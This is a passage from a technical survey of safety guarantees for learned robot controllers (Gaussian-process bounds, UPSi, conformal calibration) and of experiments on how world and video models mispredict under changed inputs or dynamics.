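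One response is to estimate the norm from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) do this with statistical guarantees for the estimate, and they tested the resulting algorithm on a real inverted pendulum. But data alone cannot determine the norm, because any finite set of measurements is also consistent with a function that has a narrow spike between two of them and therefore a much larger norm. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how the function behaves where nobody has measured it.

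Fiedler and colleagues propose removing B from the safety check. Their alternative requires only a Lipschitz constant L for the function being tuned and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a tested setting x′ gave the measurement y, then at any other setting x

f(x) ≥ y − E − L·|x − x′|

Suppose a robot kept a measured clearance of 80 cm at a tested controller setting, the sensor is accurate to 5 cm, and changing the setting by one unit alters the clearance by at most 10 cm. Every setting within 2.5 units of the tested one then leaves at least 50 cm. An engineer can check these assumptions against physics or a detailed simulator, which is an advantage over B. But the inequality fails when the dynamics change, as the Gaussian-process bound does. On a freshly polished floor, the clearance at the tested setting may no longer be 80 cm, and every conclusion drawn from that measurement could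 be wrong.

### Safe learning when the dynamics are random

Berkenkamp and Koller treat the dynamics as deterministic, with randomness only in the measurements. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, extend the approach to systems subject to random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind. Their method works without a prior model of the dynamics, but the designer must provide at least one control (a rule for steering the system over a period of time) that is known to be safe, and at least one that returns the system to a region from which it can restart.

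The algorithm runs a control many times and estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region at each moment. A kernel method extends these estimates to untested controls and gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm then tries the most uncertain control among those whose estimated safety probability minus its margin exceeds 1 − ε. It stops when the largest remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen level. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and that, with high probability, every control it tried met the safety requirement.

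The requirement applies to each time t separately. The system must be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at that time, which is weaker than requiring it to stay there throughout with the same probability. Suppose every trajectory spends a tenth of its duration outside the safe region, with these excursions spread evenly over time. At any moment 90% of trajectories are safe, which satisfies the requirement for ε = 0.1, yet no trajectory is safe from start to finish. Koller and colleagues' guarantee covers all time steps jointly and would rule this out.

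The proof also needs many runs. In one case that Brogat-Motte and colleagues work out, the number of runs per control has to grow with the cube of the number of controls. Ignoring constants, 100 controls would need about a million runs each. The method still requires upper limits on RKHS norms, which they consider a reasonable minimum of prior knowledge. They suggest overestimating the limits when in doubt, although this slows exploration.

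In their experiment, safety constraints on exploration made the model's predictions much less accurate. A simulated point moved through a plane with a patch of strong random disturbance, and the algorithm explored for 1,000 rounds. With ε = 0.1, its predictions of the safety probability across 1,000 controls had a mean squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.002 when it explored without constraints. Much of that error probably comes from underestimating the safety probability, since this kind of kernel estimate drops to zero far from its data. The model thus learned little about controls the algorithm was not allowed to try, and would reject many safe ones.

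The method is designed to handle new controls, but its learned probabilities become invalid if the distribution of starting states or the dynamics change. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work.

### UPSi: a certain set and a tube

Gaussian processes require a lot of computation on large datasets, so most recent systems use ensembles of neural networks. Frauenknecht and colleagues built the Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter (UPSi) to provide a similar guarantee for these ensembles. UPSi defines a region where it treats the ensemble's predictions as reliable, and calculates every state the system could reach while it stays in that region.

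The trusted region is the certain set. For a single quantity, UPSi computes

G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

where the two variances are the ensemble's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. G is close to 1 when the members agree and close to 0 when disagreement dominates. A state and action belong to the certain set if G, averaged over all the state variables, is at least a threshold ξ. The experiments used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9.

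Because G is a ratio, a prediction can pass with more disagreement among the members when the process is noisier. For one variable and ξ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the members' predictions can be up to a third of the noise's standard deviation. Averaging over the state variables can also hide disagreement on one of them. The drone in the benchmarks has 12 state variables, so if the members agree perfectly on 11 and disagree completely on the twelfth, the average is still 0.92 and the prediction passes.

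Inside the certain set, UPSi computes a tube of ellipsoids around the predicted path. For a single state variable, the tube's radius r grows according to

rₙ₊₁ = |F|·rₙ + w + e

where F is the factor by which the dynamics stretch small deviations, w is the largest effect of random noise in one step, and e corrects for treating curved dynamics as straight lines. A feedback controller that steers back towards the predicted path makes F smaller and keeps the tube narrow. The theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the planned actions. The filter then looks for the action closest to the proposed one for which the tube satisfies the constraints, stays in the certain set and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

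This recursion has the same form as the error bound eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε, but the tube has no term for the model's error, which ε represented in that bound. Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids include β·σ to cover the model's uncertainty. UPSi instead assumes that bias is negligible inside the certain set. If the model is biased by 1 cm per step and F is 1.1, the true state could be up to 57 cm outside the tube after 20 steps.

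The theorem also assumes that no ensemble member understates the noise inside the certain set, that the real noise has a known maximum, and that the designer knows some smoothness constants. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that suitable initialization can enforce the first of these assumptions and that a large enough network is typically unbiased. The argument about network size concerns a network's ability to fit its training data, so using a larger network would not correct its predictions for icy roads if it were trained only on dry ones.

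Suppose the five ensemble members that predicted stopping distances between 25.3 m and 25.7 m each also estimate the noise at 0.5 m. UPSi applies its test to single steps, but the same ratio for the stopping distance would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.02) = 0.93, so the prediction would pass a threshold of 0.9 despite an error of 42.5 m. The method offers more protection when the inputs have changed. If the members disagree strongly at 40 m/s, that speed falls outside the certain set and the filter keeps the car away from it. This protection requires disagreement to rise wherever the model is wrong, which has to be tested experimentally.

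A further proof shows that the filter will always find a safe action if it finds one at the start. One of its assumptions is that the certain set never shrinks as data accumulate. UPSi likewise only adds to its list of states from which it can remain safe. Both choices are sensible while the dynamics stay fixed, but after a change they would keep states in these sets even when those states no longer belong there.

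### How UPSi performed

Frauenknecht and colleagues first checked the tube itself on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 rollouts, computed the tube using the correct smoothness constants, and simulated 100,000 trajectories. The tube contained the simulated trajectories throughout, as the theorem predicts when its assumptions hold.

The version that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested as a filter leaves out the correction e and the feedback controller, and it requires only the centre of the tube to be in the certain set. It also penalises constraint violations heavily instead of forbidding them. When it finds no solution, it follows its most recent plan, and if that plan runs out, it executes the learning agent's action unfiltered. They tuned the tube's width, and for the drone it covered only 40% of the predicted noise. They state that these simplifications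 break the formal guarantees.

The benchmarks were a pendulum, the cart with its pole, and a drone that had to climb without tilting more than 10 degrees. Each algorithm learned every task from eight random starting points. Compared with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certain set, UPSi reduced constraint violations during training, most clearly for the cart and the drone. It did so while performing about as well on the tasks as agents that learned without a filter. UPSi also failed less often to find a solution:

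| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with no solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Time to compute one action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

These results are good evidence that keeping a planner in regions of low disagreement reduces accidents during learning, even without the full theory. Each benchmark's dynamics stayed the same, so the results do not test the assumption that matters most when dynamics change. The method also takes 10 seconds per action, which is far too slow for a real drone.

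### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration requires no assumptions about the model. An engineer runs the finished system on n new trajectories and gives each one a score, such as the largest gap between the predicted and actual positions. The miss rate is the probability that the next trajectory's error exceeds the stated range. To limit it to α, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the range. With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score.

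The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration trajectories and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it ranks among the top five, which happens with probability 5%. A bad model produces large scores and therefore a wide range, but the range is still valid.

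*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) builds such ranges into a planner that must avoid other moving agents. The designer chooses the probability of safety, and any method can supply the predictions, including large neural networks whose errors nobody could bound by analysis. This is probably the most practical of the guarantees for a robot that will keep working in the conditions of its calibration runs.

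The number of trajectories limits how small α can be. If there are no ties, exchangeability implies that the new error has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all n calibration errors, even the largest one the range can cover. To handle smaller values of α, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds infinity to the list of scores. A designer who asks for a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) therefore gets an infinite range, which no path can satisfy. Certifying a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 trajectories, and 1 in a million takes at least 999,999.

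Even this figure is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 99 trajectories and the largest score as the threshold, the miss rate averages 1%, but about one calibration set in 20 gives a true miss rate above 3%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose the delivery robot's errors exceed the range on every ramp and nowhere else. If ramps make up 2% of its calibration runs, the miss rate is 2%, below a limit of 5%. But if the robot later spends 40% of its day on ramps, the miss rate rises to 40%. This change in inputs is enough to break the guarantee. A change in dynamics can also break it, because trajectories on ice are not exchangeable with trajectories on dry road.

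A planner can also break exchangeability when it uses the calibration result to change its policy. People around the robot move differently under the new policy, but the calibration data came from their reactions to the old one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* handles this by starting with a cautious policy, collecting data under it, recalibrating, updating the policy and repeating the cycle.

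### Limiting false alarms and limiting missed hazards

When the scores are actual prediction errors, calibration limits how often the error exceeds the stated range. Many safety filters have to act before they can measure that error, so they calibrate a substitute such as ensemble disagreement, as Seo and colleagues' filter does. The same mathematics then limits how often the substitute exceeds its threshold, which doesn't directly limit the prediction error.

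Suppose an engineer records the disagreement on 99 ordinary drives and sets the alarm at the 95th smallest value. On another ordinary drive, the alarm goes off with a probability of at most 5%. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because the calibration drives included no hazards and so give no information about how much disagreement a hazard will produce. The alarm can therefore miss most hazards or catch most of them while the false-alarm guarantee still holds. If disagreement has the same distribution on slippery roads as on dry ones, the alarm goes off on at most 5% of slippery drives and misses the rest. If an unfamiliar speed raises disagreement far above the threshold, the alarm catches nearly every case.

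To limit how many hazards a warning system misses, engineers have to calibrate it on hazards. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) describes a system calibrated this way, which fails to alert in less than a chosen share of the situations that would become unsafe without corrective action. By the same counting argument, 19 recorded near-accidents cannot certify a miss rate below 5%. Luo notes that data from unsafe situations can be very expensive to collect. For a catastrophe, engineers would have to rely on simulations or near misses, and the guarantee would cover a real case only if it were exchangeable with those. The guarantee does not cover types of hazard that nobody has recorded.

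### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove exchangeability altogether by adjusting the range during operation. After each step the system checks whether the true outcome fell outside the range. If it did, errₜ = 1, and otherwise errₜ = 0. The update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target miss rate, λ is now a step size, and αₜ is the miss rate that the system uses to compute its current range. With a target of 0.2 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the next range. Each success raises αₜ by 0.01 and allows a narrower one. The two effects balance when one outcome in five is a miss.

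The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, αₜ changes in total by λT times the difference between the target and the average miss rate. But αₜ cannot drift far. Once it reaches zero the range becomes infinite, so the next outcome cannot be a miss, and once it reaches 1 the range is empty, so the next outcome must be one. Since αₜ stays between −λ and 1 + λ,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT)

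With the values above and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.85/50 = 0.017. *When World Models Lie*, whose safety filter uses this method, notes that the bound assumes nothing about how the data are generated. The bound therefore holds even when the inputs or the dynamics change, and no other guarantee described here holds in both cases.

However, the bound guarantees only a rate of misses. The number of misses in those 1,000 steps lies between 183 and 217, so at least 183 will occur, and the bound does not restrict when. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

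Misses are most likely just after the conditions change, while the range still reflects the old errors. Starting from αₜ = 0.2, five misses in a row can occur before the range becomes infinite. At ten steps per second, that takes half a second, but the car on the slippery road could no longer stop in time after its first step of braking. Averaging over 1,000 steps also assumes that the system survives all of them, and later successes cannot make up for a catastrophic first miss.

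### What each guarantee needs

In the table, a miss is an outcome outside the stated range.

| Method | What it guarantees | What must hold | Effect of changed inputs | Effect of changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process bound with a backup controller | Probability of any violation during operation is at most δ | Suitable kernel, valid complexity limit, fixed dynamics, safe backup region | Guarantee holds; ranges widen and the system becomes cautious | Guarantee fails; ranges stay narrow around the old dynamics |
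| Lipschitz bound on controller settings | Every accepted setting is safe | Valid Lipschitz constant, limited noise, fixed function | Guarantee holds for untested settings | Guarantee fails; old measurements mislead |
| Safe learning of random dynamics | Every control tried is safe with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment | Smooth dynamics, valid complexity limits, a safe first control, fixed starting conditions | Holds for new controls; fails for new starting states | Guarantee fails |
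| UPSi, full theory | The tube contains every reachable state | No bias and no understated noise in the certain set, known noise limit and smoothness constants | Holds if disagreement rises wherever the model is wrong | Fails if the members agree on the old dynamics |
| Conformal range from prediction errors | Average miss rate is at most α | New trajectories exchangeable with calibration runs | Miss rate can rise without limit | Miss rate can rise without limit |
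| Alarm threshold from familiar data | False-alarm rate is at most α | New familiar data exchangeable with old | Hazards trigger the alarm only if they raise the score | Score may not rise at all |
| Alarm threshold from recorded hazards | Rate of missed hazards is at most α | New hazards exchangeable with recorded ones | No guarantee for new types of hazard | No guarantee for new types of hazard |
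| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run miss rate is close to α | Feedback after every step, and survival of every miss | Average holds; misses can cluster after the change | Average holds; misses can cluster after the change |

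## Experiments on how predictions degrade under new conditions

The proofs establish when a guarantee holds. To measure how wrong a model becomes once the assumptions fail, researchers train it under one set of conditions, change something, and compare its new predictions with what actually happens. Learned models often handle new combinations of familiar objects but do much worse at speeds outside the training range. Recent video models barely respond to instructions to change gravity or friction.

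### Sensor noise and unfamiliar appearance

Planning with a learned dynamics model can fail when an object's colour changes, even though the object still moves in the same way. DINO-WM is a world model that converts each image into features with a large pretrained vision network and predicts how those features will change. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) tested it on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block into position. Planning with DINO-WM succeeded in 94% of trials when the target states came from expert demonstrations. Recolouring the agent or the block reduced success to 18%, and recolouring the background reduced it to 10%. With the original colours, success fell to 12% when the target states came from random movements.

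Models degrade less under visual changes when their training images are more varied. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) altered the background in 40% of DINO-WM's training data. In one task, five visual changes reduced the ordinary model's successes by 21.5% on average, compared with 7.8% for the model trained on the altered data. A third model, which learned to discard visual details that do not affect the task, showed no average decline.

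Sensors can also fail outright. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use the world model to decide which readings to ignore. Their method, WISER, measures surprise, the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers after a new reading. In their tests, surprise rose with noise intensity. An agent with several sensors compares subsets of them at each step and acts on the subset with the least surprise. Training with randomly missing sensors prepares the agent to act without all of them.

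An agent with a single camera has only its own predictions to use when an image is unreliable. The model reconstructs each new image. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent cleans up the image and checks it again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and acts on the model's predicted state until an acceptable image arrives.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the multi-sensor version kept earning high rewards as up to five sensors failed, though at least one sensor always kept working. The single-camera version scored highest under every type of noise in a four-lane driving task. Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the method to Cosmos-Predict2.5, a large video world model from NVIDIA. For videos generated from corrupted input, the average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but this score measures how good the video looks,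 not whether its physics is right.

The multi-sensor rule is weak because it treats any disagreement between a sensor and the model as a sensor error. On the slippery road, the speed sensor is right and the model is wrong, so keeping the least surprising sensors could discard the one reading that shows the slip. The single-camera check avoids this mistake because it evaluates each image without using the recent history. However, it could reject a clear image of an object that was not in the model's training data.

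### New combinations of familiar objects

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws. They generated their videos with two-dimensional simulators, so they always knew the correct outcome. They trained the models from scratch so that earlier training could not affect the result. In one experiment, a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four come from eight types, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. The model receives the first frame and generates the rest of the video.

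The researchers held back ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether each generated video broke the laws of physics. The largest model produced abnormal videos in 67% of the new cases when trained on 6 combinations, 18% when trained on 30, and 10% when trained on 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations produced them in 24% of cases, so model size helped too. The number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, but the number of training steps stayed the same, so variety is a more likely explanation than longer training.

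Some models also extend what they have learned to larger problems, and whether they do can depend on how they generate predictions. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution, then tested them on puzzles larger than any in training, such as box-pushing puzzles with four or five boxes instead of at most three. Models that generate one frame after another solved 32–51% of the larger puzzles, and 38–74% after further training, while models that generate all frames jointly solved almost none.

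A similar choice of structure helps physical simulators. *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022) used a network that represents a fluid as interacting particles. The network was trained on scenes with one to four straight obstacles, but without retraining it was accurate enough around curved obstacles, and around larger numbers of obstacles, for finding effective designs. It probably generalized because it learned local collision rules. A particle that hits a curved wall touches only a short, nearly straight piece of it, much like the walls in training.

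*Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a model that tracks objects in three dimensions. After training only on single objects hitting the ground, the model produced realistic collisions between several objects and plausible motion when the ground was removed. A version of Cosmos fine-tuned for comparison often left objects hanging in the air when the ground was removed, and merged several objects into one mass before they touched. These results are individual examples rather than measured error rates.

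### Values outside the training range

Kang and colleagues' best-known result concerns much simpler scenes: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc. They trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos, and tested them on speeds and sizes inside and outside the training range. Each model saw three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the ball's speed in the generated video.

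For the rolling ball, the 310-million-parameter model trained on the most data had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range. This is almost perfect, since measuring speed from a correct video gives an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000, and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

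Further experiments suggest that the models imitate the most similar training example. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds of 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0, then showed it balls moving at speeds in between. In the model's predictions, the balls sped up or slowed down towards the training speeds. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model predicted motion correctly at most of the missing speeds. In the collision task, it also handled missing combinations of speeds as long as training examples surrounded them.

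Another model was trained on fast balls moving in both directions. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, it sometimes made the ball reverse, probably because a leftward training video was the closest match. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned every blue ball into a square, which fits a pattern of colour mattering more than shape. A driving model that behaved this way could predict that an unusually fast car would slow to a familiar speed, so the car would arrive sooner than predicted.

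The balls do not respond to anyone's actions, but a robot's model must predict the effects of the robot's commands. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction in eight simulated environments, with a separate model for each. The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 1,000, over the parts of the image where something actually moved.

| Environment | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Ratio |
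|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Pouring water | Water level | 11.8 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Stacking cubes | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Moving cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| Two-joint arm | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Pushing sand | Amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Seven-joint arm | Size of the workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
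| Pushing rope | Length of the rope | 2.6 | 12.9 | 4.9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that models generalize well when the motion is simple and geometric, and less well when it involves many joints or soft materials. The rope results only partly fit this conclusion. The rope model's error rose the most in relative terms, although each push is described by just two numbers. Even then, its error was about as low as the cube model's error under familiar conditions. In some videos with new numbers of cubes, a cube suddenly disappeared.

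### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can predict accurately within its training range without having learned a rule that applies elsewhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, and on new solar systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

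The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the network had already been using that law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces. When the researchers gave it 1% of the true force values for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

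They also trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on a mass. The program found Newton's law every time from the outputs of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This comparison probably overstates the transformer's failure. The transformer had to infer the masses from positions, and a light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so part of the problem may be missing information. The experiment also tests whether knowledge transfers to a new task, not how well the model predicts orbits under different laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as unclear. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos and colleagues recovered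 the law of gravity in 2023 using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

The result still matters for safety, because cost predictors and failure classifiers depend on the same kind of transfer from a world model's latent state. In Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello, a model retrained to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model's latent state held enough information to predict legal moves, but not always enough to determine other facts about the board.

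### Altered physics and newer video models

Researchers have since tested much larger models, though usually by judging whether their videos look physically plausible. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. *PhysicsMind* (2026) found that seven video models placed objects where they looked right but had almost no reliable control over the centre of mass. *PhyGround* (2026) ran similar tests on Veo 3.1, Cosmos-Predict2.5, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2.3, with 459 human judges.

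In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test by checking whether the motion changes correctly when the physics does. They gave ten models, including Cosmos3-Nano and MiniMax-H3, a starting image and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction or initial speed. To estimate the gravity shown in a generated video, they tracked the objects, replayed the scene in a physics simulator with many different values, and chose the value that matched best. On videos from the simulator itself, this procedure recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%.

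Every model's errors were more than ten times as large as those for the simulator's videos. The gravity in the models' videos barely followed the prompts, with rank correlations between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for the simulator. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², MiniMax-H3 produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², which is closer to the Earth's 9.8 m/s².

Li and colleagues also tested models on pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower book leaves it standing. The best model predicted both outcomes correctly in at most 42% of the pairs that could be judged. MiniMax-H3 was right in up to 70% of single cases near such a tipping point but in no more than 23% of pairs, so testing one condition at a time would have made it look much more accurate.

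These models had to connect a number in a text prompt with motion, and they might do better if they were shown objects already falling slowly. The errors also come partly from the training data. A model fine-tuned on simulated videos with many values of gravity, friction and speed made smaller errors, even for types of interaction it had not trained on, and it also improved on real videos. The equivalent for the braking car would be a log from roads with different friction, with the friction measured on each.

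### The case that missing data explains the errors

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) use "hallucination" for predictions that look realistic but depart from the real dynamics. They argue that it occurs mainly where training data are sparse. If so, a model could detect where its own predictions are unreliable, and engineers could fix them with more data. To test this, Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to arcade games, and kept ten further tasks for testing.

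The researchers distinguish three kinds of failure. The model can represent the scene incorrectly, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from training. It can predict the same future whatever action the agent takes. The rollout can also drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a goal.

Three signals help detect these failures without the true outcome. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is turned into an image and back. The second measures how much a prediction changes while the model refines it, and the third measures the spread among several random samples. On 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each signal's correlation with the actual quality of the rollout was about 0.8 in absolute value. The signals also detected ignored actions better than the amount of motion in the scene did, but motion alone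 was almost as good at detecting drifting rollouts. *MEND* (2026) builds on this type of detection by locating the suspicious parts of a predicted scene and correcting only those.

On the ten new tasks, the original model's squared error was about 17 times that of repeating the last frame. Most of this error came from encoding the images incorrectly. Retraining only the part that predicts motion hardly helped, while retraining the image encoder as well helped a lot. Hansen and Wang collected only 50 trajectories per task in several ways and compared the results. In the table, each increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error, and a positive number means a lower error than repeating the last frame.

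| Data for further training | Rollout quality (decibels) | Task score when planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model expects errors | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

This is good evidence that a modest amount of data can correct predictions in an unfamiliar environment. It also supports the idea that a model can help choose which data to collect. The task scores are less certain because they come from only three attempts per task, and all the tasks were simulated.

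Broad training sometimes makes extra data unnecessary. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested a world model on robot tasks it had not trained on. The model generated realistic videos for most of them, but quality dropped sharply when the objects were new. With 500 examples from the new tasks, it beat a model trained from scratch on 2,500. These results measure visual quality. Learning to predict the future may also make robots slightly more robust. In *DINO-WAM* (2026), it raised a small robot policy's average success under altered conditions from 45.3% to 47.8%.

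Hansen and Wang's explanation fits changed inputs better than changed dynamics. Their new tasks looked different, so the change was detectable from the model's inputs, unlike in the braking car example. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) add that contacts, hidden objects and changed physical properties may appear only under particular behaviours or settings, which a dataset can easily miss.

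### Inferring changed dynamics from recent history

A robot's recent motion may reveal a change that the current image does not show. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for training walking robots in simulation, relies on this. It first trains a policy to walk using the true friction, load and motor strength, compressed into a short list of numbers. These true values are not available on a real robot, so the method then trains a second network to estimate the list from the robot's latest states and actions.

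A context-aware dynamics model applies the same idea to prediction. It summarizes recent transitions in a context vector c and predicts

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, c)

A model trained across many masses or friction levels learns which features of recent motion matter for prediction. The vector that encodes this motion need not identify friction itself. A heavy load and a weak motor may produce the same recent motion, and the model can treat them alike as long as they also lead to the same future motion.

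If the braking car had such a model, trained on both dry and slippery roads, a tenth of a second of full braking could show that it was slowing at 2.9 m/s² instead of 7.8 m/s². A brief brake test 100 m before the obstacle would leave enough room to stop. But the tyres grip on both roads during gentle braking at 2 m/s², so a car that had only braked gently would have the same history, and therefore the same context vector, on either road. Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 would be a different problem, because it lies outside the range the model was trained on.

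*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) measures how well recent prediction errors can be used to correct for changed conditions without retraining the world model, DINO-WM. Its method, ACTUS, compares the model's predictions with what happened, raises an alarm if they differ too much, and corrects later plans. The changes tested include rotating or scaling the effect of the agent's actions. ACTUS detected all 113 shifts, 104 of them after the first block of actions, with no false alarms in normal runs.

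In one set of 48 shifts on Push-T, success fell from 78% to 22% without correction, and ACTUS restored it to 68%. On a task with a cube, success fell from 50% to 36%, and ACTUS recovered only half of the loss, raising it to 43%. These are among the strongest results for changed dynamics. The robot still has to act before it can detect the shift, so the method suits errors that the robot can survive.

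### Keeping plans close to the training data

A planner can also avoid futures in which its model is likely to be wrong. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add this to DINO-WM. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the world model. It should reconstruct familiar latent states well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each candidate plan, the planner adds up

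L = L_goal + w·Σ L_novelty

where L_goal is the distance from the goal at the end of the plan, L_novelty the reconstruction error of each predicted state, and w the weight on staying close to familiar states.

The training sets were deliberately small. The final distance from the goal fell by 7% when pushing small particles, 27% when pushing rope and 42% when moving cloth. Each figure is an average over only five scenes and uses the best weight for that task. With half the best weight, the method did worse than plain DINO-WM on the particle task.

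Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, even when they would be better. This could be unsafe if the only way to avoid an accident is an unusual manoeuvre. Like ensemble disagreement, the method also gives no warning of a slippery road that looks dry.

### When a prediction error is an error about danger

A model's average error can be low even if its prediction misses the one object that matters. In Xue and colleagues' cube experiment, each image has 240 by 240 pixels, and the average squared error was about 0.003 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the model erased a 20 by 20 pixel obstacle whose brightness differs from the background by 0.5, the error would rise by only 0.0017. Making the whole image too bright by 0.06 would add 0.0036 and might not affect safety. Measuring error only on pixels where something actually moved does not solve the problem,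 because a stationary obstacle could vanish from the prediction without affecting the score.

Real results show the same mismatch. Li and colleagues found that repeating the first frame beat all ten video models on standard measures of visual similarity, even though that amounts to predicting that nothing moves. In Hansen and Wang's tests, further training on random actions greatly improved the predictions, but the task score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. The drop may be noise, given the few attempts, but planning clearly did not improve as much as the predictions did.

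*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that researchers must evaluate prediction and planning separately. A model can get textures and shadows wrong and still predict every collision. Li and colleagues' paired tests come closer to measuring what matters for a safety constraint, because they check whether a particular event happens under one condition and not under another. The equivalent for a robot would be to count, separately for familiar and new conditions, how often the model predicts no contact before a real collision.

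## Experiments comparing ensemble disagreement with true prediction error

Ensemble disagreement, the spread among the members' predictions, is the usual warning that a model may be wrong. A good signal is higher for worse predictions, matches the size of the actual error, and rises when conditions change. Disagreement can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

Most studies test whether disagreement ranks predictions by error using rank correlation, which is 1 if more disagreement always means a larger error and 0 if the two are unrelated. To test whether the disagreement is the right size, they measure coverage, the share of true outcomes that lie within a given number of standard deviations of the prediction. If errors are Gaussian and the spread is correct, coverage is 68% for one standard deviation and 95% for two.

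### Early results in favour of ensembles

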